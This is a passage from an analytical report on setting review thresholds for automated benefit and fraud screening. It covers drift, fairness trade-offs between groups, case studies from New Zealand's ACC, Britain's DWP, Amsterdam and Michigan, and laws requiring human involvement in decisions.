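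Deng proves that some assumption about drift is unavoidable. Two worlds could have identical past audits and identical scores today, yet every claim the system is about to pay could be sound in one and improper in the other. The agency doesn't yet know whether any of these claims is sound, so it sees the same data in both worlds and must make the same decision. If it pays the claims automatically, its error rate is 0% in one world and 100% in the other. Without an assumption about drift, then, no procedure that pays claims automatically using only this data can guarantee an error rate below 100%.

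The second world is absurd for a benefits agency, and officials may have good reasons to rule it out, but those reasons have to come from outside the data, such as knowing that the rules and the application form haven't changed. Deng tried to estimate a suitable allowance from the early part of each dataset but found the audit histories too sparse to be useful.

In a simulation where the current error rate was slightly above the limit, the program wrongly approved the threshold in at most 4% of trials when managers had set the right allowance, but in up to 61% when they had set half that amount. Setting one and a half times the right amount almost eliminated wrongful approvals, but also cut the chance of approving a safe threshold from 29.5% to 1.2%.

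### Results on three datasets

Deng tested the framework on online card payments (IEEE-CIS), European card transactions (ULB-Worldline) and Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++). These are the results with no allowance for drift:

| | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approved cases | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Cases automated | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Total human workload | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
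| How often workload passed 30% | 8.8% | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| How often workload passed 50% | 0% | 40.8% | 10.8% |

Automation and workload add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases. Average fraud among the approved cases stayed within the limits. The bottom two rows count individual periods over ten repetitions of the random audits, and they show why a manager shouldn't staff for the average. On the ULB data, a team able to review half of all transactions would have had more capacity than the average workload required, but would still have been short-staffed in two periods out of five.

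In a comparison of audit rates on the IEEE-CIS data, more auditing reduced the workload only up to a point. People had to review 27% of cases at a 5% audit rate, 23% at 10% and 38% at 30%. At 5% there were too few audits to justify automation, and at 30% the audits took up the time that automation had saved.

Deng simulated all the audits because the datasets contain no real audit assignments or analysts' decisions. Deng chose cases at random, revealed their recorded labels after an artificial delay and treated those labels as the truth. Real auditors would take longer on some files and would sometimes be wrong.

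The tests also don't show that constant re-checking was worth the effort. Deng tried thresholds that were set from early audits and never updated. They required slightly more review than the framework on the IEEE-CIS data (26% against 24%) but less on the other two datasets (29% against 46%, and 39% against 43%). Average fraud among approved cases also stayed within the limits on those two. The framework might be more useful in a period of serious drift.

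Allowing for drift quickly reduced automation on the three datasets. When managers assumed that the error rate could rise by 2.5% of the limit in each period, automation fell to 5.4% on IEEE-CIS and ULB and to 59.5% on Elliptic++. When they assumed a rise of 10% of the limit, automation stopped on all three.

Deng then predicted that automation would again stop at the 10% allowance in a stress test on synthetic bank account applications. Automation hardly changed, at 99.2%, and the test failed in all ten repetitions. The evidence was only about a month old, so the allowance used up little of the limit. Deng concludes that no single allowance works in every case as a signal to return to human review.

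The 2% limit was also very loose for that dataset, because only 1.3% of the applications were fraudulent. The bank could have approved every one and stayed below the limit. The invented agency would have the same problem if it chose a 2% limit, since 2% of all its claims are improper. An error limit restricts automation only if it is well below the share of all cases that are fraudulent or improper.

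### Checking different groups of claimants

One threshold can affect two groups very differently even when the score is equally good for both. Suppose 20,000 of the invented agency's claimants are self-employed and 6% of their claims are improper. The other 80,000 are employees, and 1% of their claims are improper, so the overall rate is still 2%. The score separates improper claims from sound ones equally well in both groups (d′ is 2). It is also calibrated in each, so a score of 0.04 means a 4% chance that the claim is improper in either group.

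| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claims flagged | 22% | 4.4% |
| Improper claims missed | 11% | 39% |
| Precision | 21% | 12% |

An honest self-employed claimant is about five times as likely to face a review as an honest employee. The threshold is the same for both, but a self-employed person's claim needs less evidence to reach 4% because its starting odds are higher.

This pattern caused a famous dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be true. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County,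 Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and one equation links the base rate to the errors:

false-alarm rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false-alarm rates and miss rates can't both be equal unless prediction is perfect. They can have equal precision and equal miss rates, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, but only if their false-alarm rates differ.

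Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, sound cases have the same average score in both groups, and improper cases do too. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

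Simple algebra shows why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *b*. If *s* is the average score of sound claims and *t* the average score of improper claims, then

*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *s* = *b*, so *b* = *s* / (1 − *t* + *s*)

Two groups with the same *s* and *t* must therefore have the same *b*. The exception is a perfect score, where *s* is 0 and *t* is 1, which makes the formula 0 divided by 0. The result concerns average scores, so a calibrated score could still give two groups the same error rates at one threshold, but the groups' precision would then have to differ.

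An agency can equalise error rates by using a separate threshold for each group. If the invented agency raised the threshold for self-employed people to 0.21, both groups would have a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and a miss rate of 39%. About 3,230 fewer honest self-employed people would face a review, but the agency would miss about 330 more improper claims and its total cost would rise by about £185,000. It would review an employee's claim with a 5% chance of being improper but pay a self-employed person's claim with a 15% chance without checking it, which the employee could call unfair.

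Equal rates can also come from treating one group worse. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a shared threshold of 0.50 gives false-alarm rates of 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9%, which makes the two rates almost equal but doesn't help anyone in the first group.

Which error rate an agency equalizes should depend on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false-alarm rates for a decision to detain someone. A benefits flag resembles a second look if the review takes an hour, but if payment stops for weeks, the false-alarm rate matters much more to the claimant.

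Selective labels also complicate these comparisons. If an agency has reviewed self-employed people more often, it will have found more of their improper claims, and their base rate may look higher than it is. A random audit avoids this but needs enough files from each group. Fewer than 300 of the 1,600 audits proposed above would be of self-employed people, which is too few to measure their miss rate precisely. The agency would have to audit self-employed people at a higher rate and weight the results.

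### Recording a change of threshold

An agency that moves its threshold should write down its reasons and its predictions before it sees the results. Otherwise, nobody can later tell a sound decision from a lucky one. Suppose the invented agency raises its threshold to 0.086 because its team can review only 5,000 claims. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | From 0.04 to 0.086 on 1 April, with the same version of the score |
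| Decision-maker and reason | Head of claims; 10,050 flags a year and capacity for 5,000 |
| Costs assumed | £40 for a review, £1,000 for a missed improper claim, nothing for delay |
| Evidence | 1,600 random audits of automatic payments, nine improper, average age three months |
| Drift allowance | The largest rise in the error rate that managers consider plausible, and why |
| Expected effect | Improper claims flagged fall from 74% to 59%; sound claims flagged fall from 8.7% to 3.9% |
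| Effect on groups | False-alarm and miss rates for employees and self-employed people, before and after |
| Trigger for reconsidering | 21 or more improper claims in the next 1,600 audits |

The agency should also store each claim's score, the threshold in force that day, the route the claim took and its chance of being selected for audit. Analysts need that last figure to weight the audit results correctly.

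Raising a threshold is easier to justify from past data than lowering one. Officials have already reviewed claims that score between 0.04 and 0.086, so the agency knows that about 6% of them are improper. After raising the threshold, it will stop learning about these claims unless it keeps checking some. Reviewing one in 20 of them at random would take about 250 of the team's 5,000 reviews a year. If the agency lowered its threshold to 0.01 instead, its only evidence about the newly flagged claims would come from the few hundred in the random audit.

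## What happened when benefits agencies flagged claims for review?

In New Zealand, Britain and Michigan, reviewers upheld a minority of the flags for which figures exist. None of the agencies has published a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how many improper claims went unflagged. The agencies were also looking for different things, so their figures are hard to compare.

### New Zealand's tool for finding claims to suspend

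The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), New Zealand's public accident insurer, pays weekly compensation to people whose injuries keep them off work. ACC said in a reply to an information request that section 117(1) of the Accident Compensation Act allows it to suspend or cancel an entitlement. In October 2025 it began testing a tool called "Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes" (HICO), which looks for claims ACC might suspend. ACC has used the tool fully since June 2026.

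The most detailed account is Bradley's (2026) report for the public broadcaster RNZ, *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, which draws on ACC's internal documents. The tool, HICO, runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. It processes medical notes, letters from health providers, scans, and transcripts of "recovery check-in" conversations between claimants and case managers.

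The trial covered people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days. Each person had been scanned in the past six months and held a current medical certificate indicating they would remain unable to work. ACC excluded complex claims, severe injuries, injuries from surgical mesh or childbirth, and claims it classes as sensitive.

A claim in the trial went through these steps:

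1. The model put it into one of three classes: "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess".
2. If the class was "suspend", the system created a task for a case manager, who had to treat it as high priority and review the claim within 72 hours.
3. The case manager could refer the claim to a clinical adviser.
4. The adviser gave an opinion, which could lead to the suspension of payments.

Bradley mentions no numerical score, so HICO's threshold is probably set in the prompt, the written instructions that ACC gives the model. A model told to flag any sign of ineligibility should flag more claims than one told to flag only clear evidence. ACC blacked out the prompts before releasing the documents, saying that publishing them could allow "improper gain or improper advantage".

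A threshold written into a prompt is harder to control than a numerical one. Rewriting the prompt may change the threshold, the model's ability to separate the two kinds of claim, or both, whereas changing the threshold on a numerical score only moves the agency along the same ROC curve. The agency can tell what a rewrite changed only by testing the prompt on claims with known answers.

### Three versions

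ACC tried three versions of the model, changing the selection criteria and prompts between them. Bradley writes that the first flagged roughly 80% of claims for potential suspension, and that staff later found these flags to be false positives. The second flagged far fewer. ACC settled on the third, which it called more "balanced". That version flagged about half of the claims it screened.

When staff reviewed claims manually, clinical advisers recommended suspension in about 15% of them. The share rose to 23.5% with HICO. If the 23.5% refers to flagged claims, more than three-quarters of the tool's flags did not lead to a recommendation to suspend.

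The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the misses, on two assumptions. The first is that the 23.5% comes from the third version. The second is that the manually reviewed claims were like the ones the tool screened, so that advisers would have recommended suspension in 15% of those too. For every 100 claims screened, that gives:

| | Adviser would recommend suspension | Adviser would not | Total |
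|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

On these figures, the tool missed about one in five of the claims that advisers would have picked out and flagged 45% of all other claims. Under the bell-curve model, d′ would be about 0.9, less than half the invented agency's value of 2. If staff had chosen claims for manual review because they already looked doubtful, advisers would have picked out less than 15% of all screened claims, and the tool would have missed fewer. The share can't be below about 12%, because the claims that were flagged and that advisers would have picked out already make up that much of the total.

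The same reasoning helps interpret Bradley's figure for the first version, which could mean either that the model flagged 80% of the claims or that 80% of its flags were false. If the model flagged 80 of every 100 claims and advisers would have acted on only 15 of those 100, at least 65 of the 80 flags (81%) were false. The two readings therefore imply much the same precision at that base rate.

When ACC put the tool into full use, it widened the group that HICO screens from people who had received weekly compensation for at least 70 days to those who had received it for at least 50. This threshold on claim length is separate from how much evidence the model needs to flag a claim. People with a sprain are more likely to still be recovering after 50 days than after 70, so the base rate among the added claims may be lower and the flags may be less precise than in the trial. ACC has published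 no new figures for the wider group.

### Why a recommendation is not proof

An obvious explanation for the rise from 15% to 23.5% is that the tool chose better claims to review. The tool could also have changed how reviewers judged the claims they received.

The published results don't show whether the tool improved the selection of claims, because advisers going along with its flags could produce the same rate of recommended suspensions. Suppose the tool had no skill, and only 15 of every 100 flagged claims deserved suspension. If advisers recognised all 15 but went along with the flag in one in ten of the other 85, they would recommend suspension in 8.5 additional cases, making 23.5 in total, which is the rate ACC measured.

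The procedure gave advisers some encouragement to agree. According to Bradley, staff who referred a claim were told to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", wording that assumes the conclusion. The pre-written question sent to the adviser was more open, asking whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the covered injury. But it still directed attention to one reason for stopping payment, and an adviser with a thin file could answer "no" because nobody had looked for the evidence.

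ACC could find out how much the presentation matters by randomly dividing the flagged claims. Advisers would receive half of them in the usual way, and the other half without the tool's classification and with a neutral question. With about 330 claims in each half, ACC would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a difference as large as 8.5 percentage points. It has flagged more than enough claims since June to run this test.

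Even an adviser who ignores the flag may lack the evidence to decide correctly. Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents claimants, warns that a sprain or strain can hide an undiagnosed injury, according to News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. An adviser working from the same notes as the model would not find that injury either, but a new examination might reveal it.

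The dispute is often about what caused the incapacity, so a current medical certificate doesn't settle it. ACC calls this issue "causation" and argues that a sprain should not have kept someone off work for months, or that the remaining symptoms come from a condition the person already had (RNZ, 2025). A claimant can therefore be unfit for work and still lose the payments. Whether stopping them is correct depends on a medical judgment about which competent people may disagree.

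Advisers' standards can also change. Forster says clinical advisers, who are usually physiotherapists, now concentrate on whether the covered injury caused the problem, and often blame a degenerative condition (News Wire, *ACC suspension letters near 70,000 this year, four times the 2021 total*, 2026, also AI-written from RNZ's reporting). If advisers became stricter between the manual reviews and the trial, the suspension rate would have risen even with the same tool and the same claimants.

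Appeals give some evidence about wrong decisions, but they don't show this tool's error rate. News Wire reports that most of the clients Forster represented after recent suspensions got them overturned with medical evidence, though this could take months. Those clients had a lawyer and probably had better cases than average. News Wire also reports that ACC says 73% of formal reviews indicate it makes the right decisions. That figure covers all ACC decisions, and Forster says many people give up on the review process because it is swamped.

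### How many people has the tool affected?

Bradley's report gives two totals for the claims flagged since June 2026, 2,177 and 2,117. One is probably a misprint, but the difference is too small to matter here. If the trial's 23.5% still applied, advisers would have recommended suspension in about 500 cases and reviewed more than 1,600 other claimants without recommending it. If the tool did no better than chance and advisers accepted one in ten of the flags they should have rejected, about 180 of the 500 recommendations would be wrong.

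These are projections. ACC did not give RNZ a breakdown of what happened to the flagged claims, so the actual number of suspensions could be much higher or lower.

Forster told RNZ that thousands of clients might not know that AI had contributed to their suspension. That number looks too high given the published total, unless nearly every flag ended in a suspension or many more came from the trial. His complaint that claimants don't know is more plausible, because ACC's own risk review found that the agency had not clearly explained the tool to its staff and recommended making more information public.

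The tool also can't account for most of the recent rise in suspensions. News Wire reports that ACC sent 17,310 letters suspending entitlements in 2021 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if every flagged claim had led to one letter, the tool would have produced only about 3% of the 2026 total. The rise must come mostly from other changes at ACC, which has been under political pressure to reduce long-term claims.

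ACC describes the 2,117 flagged claims as a small percentage of the more than two million it receives each year. That comparison makes the tool sound more selective than it is, because the tool screens only claims for minor injuries that have led to at least 50 days of weekly compensation. If it still flags about half of the claims it screens, it has screened little more than 4,000 since June.

ACC's poor records make it hard to tell from later events whether suspensions were correct. In 2025, ACC told Forster that it would have to review all the claims manually to explain why people had left the long-term pool, according to RNZ. In the year to June 2026, 11,262 long-term claims left the pool, according to News Wire. ACC had no recorded reason for 5,085 of them, and another 1,826 people later went back on weekly compensation.

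Many of those exits were unrelated to HICO, and someone can return because an old injury has flared up. But if ACC kept the same records for flagged claims, it could compare how many people returned after a suspension with how many returned after leaving for other reasons. That would be a late and incomplete check on wrongful refusals. ACC doesn't routinely track whether people are working after they leave.

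### What was the tool looking for?

ACC says that HICO does not recommend or decide anything. Michael Dreyer, ACC's deputy chief executive for technology and data, told RNZ that a case manager takes any step towards suspension. A review can also end with no further action, or with extra rehabilitation or financial support. During the trial, RNZ (2025) reported a similar explanation, that AI helped ACC identify people who might benefit from further review so that they received the right support.

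The internal documents describe a narrower aim of identifying claims that clinical advisers could suspend quickly. ACC should not necessarily suspend a claim just because it can do so quickly. The file might be short, for instance, because a specialist has not yet seen the patient. Two goals of the trial were to increase the percentage of decisions to suspend under section 117 and the share of claims on which advisers took some action, which could include giving more help. The trial could meet both goals even if those actions were wrong.

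Forster mainly objects to this choice of target. He says ACC could use the technology to look for missing diagnoses, treatment or rehabilitation, but is using it to select people to leave. His point holds even if HICO is accurate, because finding a person who needs an operation would not count as a success for a model meant to find claims to suspend.

ACC defends the target by saying that staying on compensation too long can harm people as well as cost money. News Wire reports that ACC argued in its privacy assessment that these people risk losing the job they had before the injury. The long-term projects around the tool have the same two aims. ACC's *Turnaround plan* for 2025–26 includes supporting people at risk of entering the long-term claims pool and helping those who are no longer eligible "to transition to independence".

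Returning to work sooner would benefit someone who has recovered. But the trial results can't show how many suspended people had recovered, because ACC measured suspensions rather than recoveries.

ACC also examined the trial for bias and found that the tool treated people fairly across gender, age and ethnicity. It warned that some age groups were too small for certainty and planned a fuller assessment. The risks it listed included false statements by the model, drift, staff relying too much on the tool, and unfair outcomes for Māori. Bradley's report does not give ACC's measures of fairness. If ACC compared only the share of each group that the tool flagged, it could have missed a difference between groups in how often the flags were wrong.

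### Britain's Universal Credit reviews

Britain's DWP is testing a machine-learning model on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, which re-examines existing Universal Credit claims for wrong payments. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reports that the model helps choose which claims to review, and that officials make every decision on the selected cases. DWP has not published the model's threshold, precision or miss rate, and says some of the criteria must stay secret to protect the benefit system.

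The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can use this figure as a baseline for judging the new model, but it does not measure the model's own precision.

Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* gives the Lab's account of what a review involves. DWP re-examines more than a million awards a year. Claimants have 14 days to supply evidence, which may mean finding documents from years ago, and they risk losing the benefit if they don't. If 21% of reviews find something wrong, about 790,000 of every million find nothing.

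That doesn't prove that DWP reviews too many people. Only 15% of the invented agency's flags are correct, yet its threshold still gives the lowest cost. If each error cost £1,000, a review with a 21% chance of finding one would be worth up to £210. That £210 has to cover the claimant's two weeks of work and worry as well as the official's time. The 21% is also an average. Reviews nearest the threshold should find fewer errors than the rest, and DWP would drop those reviews if it raised the threshold.

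To judge how well it now selects claims for review, DWP would need to compare the 21% with the share of all Universal Credit claims that contain an error. If that share were 10%, the reviews would find errors about twice as often as reviews of randomly chosen claims, but if it were 20%, the selection would add almost nothing.

DWP overpaid 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024–25, according to Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a release from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Dividing 21% by 3.3% does not show that the reviews are six times better than chance, because 3.3% is a share of money across all benefits and 21% is a share of reviewed claims for one of them. A small overpayment and a completely fraudulent claim each count as one error in the 21%, but they affect the 3.3% by very different amounts.

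A DWP spokesperson defended the programme, telling IBTimes UK that the reviews had saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, said that the AI trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

The fairest comparison between the model and DWP's present method would hold the number of reviews fixed. If the model raised the share of reviews that found an error from 21% to 30%, a million reviews would find 90,000 more errors and trouble 90,000 fewer people whose payments were correct. DWP could measure this by selecting some claims with the model, some by its present method and some at random. The random group would also show what kinds of error both methods tend to miss.

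Readers also can't tell from the savings figure whether the reviews catch the largest overpayments. Ranking claims by the probability of any error might fill the queue with small mistakes, while also factoring in the amount at stake would find fewer errors but could save more. DWP's critics and defenders could then cite different results from the same test.

### DWP's fairness evidence

The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. DWP's own internal assessment of a fraud-detection model also found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", according to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, which cites The Guardian.

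"Statistically significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The term doesn't indicate how large the difference is, or whether honest people in one group faced more reviews. The groups may have different base rates, or past investigations may have concentrated on one group. These causes need different remedies, and DWP can't tell them apart from reviewed claims alone. Its later assessment of the advances model doesn't help, because it gives no false-alarm rate for any group.

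Fairness also depends on which errors an agency looks for. The Public Accounts Committee's release in Wired-Gov puts overpayments at £9.5 billion in 2024–25. That year, people missed out on about £3.7 billion because they had not told DWP about a change, such as a disability that had got worse. Official errors caused a further £1.2 billion of underpayments. An agency that judges its model by the money it saves has little reason to flag claims from people who are owed more.

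### When the reviewer has the wrong rule

A human check can fail because the official follows bad guidance. Flawed guidance led DWP to wrongly record 26,000 carers as having been overpaid carer's allowance, and it pursued some of them for the debt. DWP has promised to correct the records, but it must review 200,000 cases over about two years to find the people affected. Roughly one in eight of those cases should turn out to be wrong.

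No score caused those mistakes. But if DWP had trained a model on the officials' findings, the model would have learned to flag honest carers, and officials following the same guidance would have confirmed the flags. The model's precision and its rate of agreement with officials would both have looked excellent.

Another DWP tool has no review threshold, and an official reviews every case. The tool helps register claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, by matching the condition a claimant enters to the closest one on a central list. The Independent reports that the first version, used from 2020 to 2024, matched correctly only 35% of the time because it compared spellings. The current version is right 87% of the time.

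The improvement cut the corrections officials have to make from 65 in every 100 claims to 13. It may also have made the remaining mistakes easier to overlook, since people watch less closely for rare errors. DWP says it trains staff to check the result and not simply accept it. If officials overlooked one wrong match in ten, 1.3% of claims would go forward with the wrong condition. DWP's 87% figure is the accuracy of the match before the human check, and DWP has not published how many errors remain afterwards.

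Banks are the newest source of flags for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announced the first notice requiring a bank to check accounts that receive benefits against eligibility rules. Banks will look for signs of undeclared savings or of stays abroad longer than the rules allow. DWP emphasises that a flag only identifies a case for further enquiry and does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing.

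A rule of this kind has a threshold that is easy to understand, such as an amount of savings, but it still produces false alarms, for example when a claimant is looking after a relative's money. The £1.2 billion in the announcement is what DWP expects to save by 2030–31. DWP can't yet report the check's precision because the check has only just begun. The Public Accounts Committee has asked DWP to report every year on how often it uses its new powers and what impact they have. That report would be much more useful if it included the number of flagged accounts that turned out to be in order.

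### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from Smart Check, its model for scoring welfare applications, before using it on real applicants. MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and any earlier claims, and flagged those with high scores for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants, so the developers changed the weights on the training examples until the gap narrowed.

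In the 2023 live pilot, the bias reappeared in another form, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more applications for investigation than the caseworkers did, and was no better at finding those that deserved it. The city, which had hoped for fewer and better-chosen investigations, abandoned the project.

The correction had worked on past cases but failed on new ones, which is a reason to repeat any fairness test after a system goes live. Amsterdam did compare the model with its existing staff and stopped the pilot in time in response to the results, though that doesn't make the pilot a success. Caseworkers' decisions were also an imperfect standard. The city couldn't know what both the caseworkers and the model had missed without fully checking the applications that neither had selected.

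### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. When records seemed to conflict, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. It could treat a late or missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud, which went much further than referring the claim for review. Many people had stopped claiming benefits long before and never saw the questionnaire. After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded the money back with heavy penalties.

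The 93% error rate that made MiDAS notorious came from the state's review of some of these cases. Charette (2018), in the IEEE Spectrum article *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of a larger one:

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together the two groups contain about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70% of the total. Findings were wrong much less often in cases with human involvement, but the agency did not assign cases to the two routes at random. Staff may have received stronger cases, so the table can't show how much of the difference was due to their involvement.

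More than two in five findings of fraud were wrong even when a person was involved. "Some human involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a brief step in a process the system had already started. The review covered only people the agency had accused, so it does not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed.

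## Which decisions must a person make whatever the score?

Several laws require a person to make certain decisions however confident the system is. These are usually refusals, such as turning down a benefit claim or declining to pay for an operation. Such a rule removes the upper limit of the review band, which affects at most about 20 of the invented agency's 100,000 claims. How much the rule protects claimants depends on what the law counts as a refusal and on what the reviewer does with the file.

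### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Awarding a benefit has a legal effect, just as refusing one does, so an agency that pays claims by machine would normally need a national law allowing it.

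In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision to refuse a woman a loan. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on a factual finding by the German court, that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

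The legal status of a score therefore depends on how people use it. With perfect reviewers, only 15% of the invented agency's flags end in a refusal, so the flag hardly determines the outcome. Suppose the agency sent officials only claims scoring 0.99 and asked them to confirm the refusals. Careful officials would confirm about 99 in 100. A court that looked only at that figure might conclude that the score was the decision, even though someone had read every file. By the same measure, careless officials who refused half of all flagged claims at random would look more independent.

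### What makes human involvement meaningful?

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The new version, in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, came fully into force on 5 February 2026. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics.

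The Act allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A person might therefore get involved only if the claimant asks. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records, so decisions about disability benefits are harder to automate than decisions about help with rent. The general rules cover any decision with a legal effect, good or bad, while the equivalent rules for law enforcement cover only adverse ones.

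The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or don't qualify. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the rules if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could intervene but never does would pass that test, though the review would be only nominal. In meaningful review, the reviewer examines the case and has the evidence, skill, time and authority to reach a different answer. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a London local government body and a law firm, also calls for review that is timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

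Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. It doesn't require a person to make each decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 doesn't yet bind these systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefits systems.

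Canada's rules for federal departments avoid the argument SCHUFA made because they also cover systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department must find its system's impact level by completing the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, that level determines the safeguards, and a person must make the final decision at the upper two of the four levels.

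Canada therefore decides for each system, not each case, whether a person must make the final decision, so a low score can't exempt an individual case from that requirement. The department must update its assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. Moving a threshold from 0.04 to 0.01 might not count as either kind of change, even though it would nearly triple the hypothetical agency's review queue.

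### Medical denials in California and Arizona

California's SB 1120 prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law has applied to health insurers since 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer's *This new year California imposes guardrails on the use of AI*.

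California also requires a clinician to make any decision to "modify" a request, such as approving only ten of 20 physiotherapy sessions. "Delay" may cover cases where software flags a request that then waits three days for a clinician. The law separately gives insurers five business days for ordinary requests and at most 72 hours for urgent ones, counted from when they have the information they need. An insurer that lowers its threshold must therefore have enough clinicians to read the extra files in time.

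SB 1120 also requires that a written refusal sent to the treating provider include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. That professional may have to explain the refusal over the phone, and so has a reason to read the file first.

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The enacted law does not mention AI. An early version would have banned the use of AI to deny claims, but the legislature removed that ban.

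*Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), by the Arizona Medical Association, the doctors' group behind the bill, describes the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. That is a reasonable summary, but the word "solely" could still allow a director to rely on the software almost entirely. The law also refers only to denials, so an insurer could argue that approving 10 of 20 sessions needs no review. The law's advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a program counts as AI, because the director has the same duty whatever produced the recommendation.

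### Four routes to a German tax official

Germany's tax code, the Abgabenordnung, allows tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Section 88(5), which took effect in 2017, lets them use automated risk management systems to decide which cases need further investigation. It sets four minimum requirements:

1. Random selection must send a sufficient number of cases to officials for a full check.
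2. Officials must check the matters that the system flags.
3. Officials must be able to choose cases for a full check themselves.
4. The tax authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its aims.

If a tax return could lead to a fully automated assessment, sections 150(7) and 155(4) require the form to have a space where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should deal with. Filling it in is a reason for an official to handle the case.

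The routes find different problems. The invented agency's flags would miss the gang with stolen identities, but a random check could find one of the gang's claims. An official who noticed several claims with the same bank account could pull them all, whatever their scores. A claimant whose circumstances don't fit the form could say so before the system got the award wrong.

An agency that copied this design would have to keep the results of its random audits separate from those of the payments its officials choose to check. Suppose the agency audits 1,600 automatic payments at random and finds nine improper claims, while its officials pick another 400 that look odd and find 40. Pooling the two sets of results gives an error rate of 2.5%, more than four times the true rate of about 0.6%. Choosing payments that look odd helps officials find improper claims, but it also means their results can't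 be used to estimate the miss rate.

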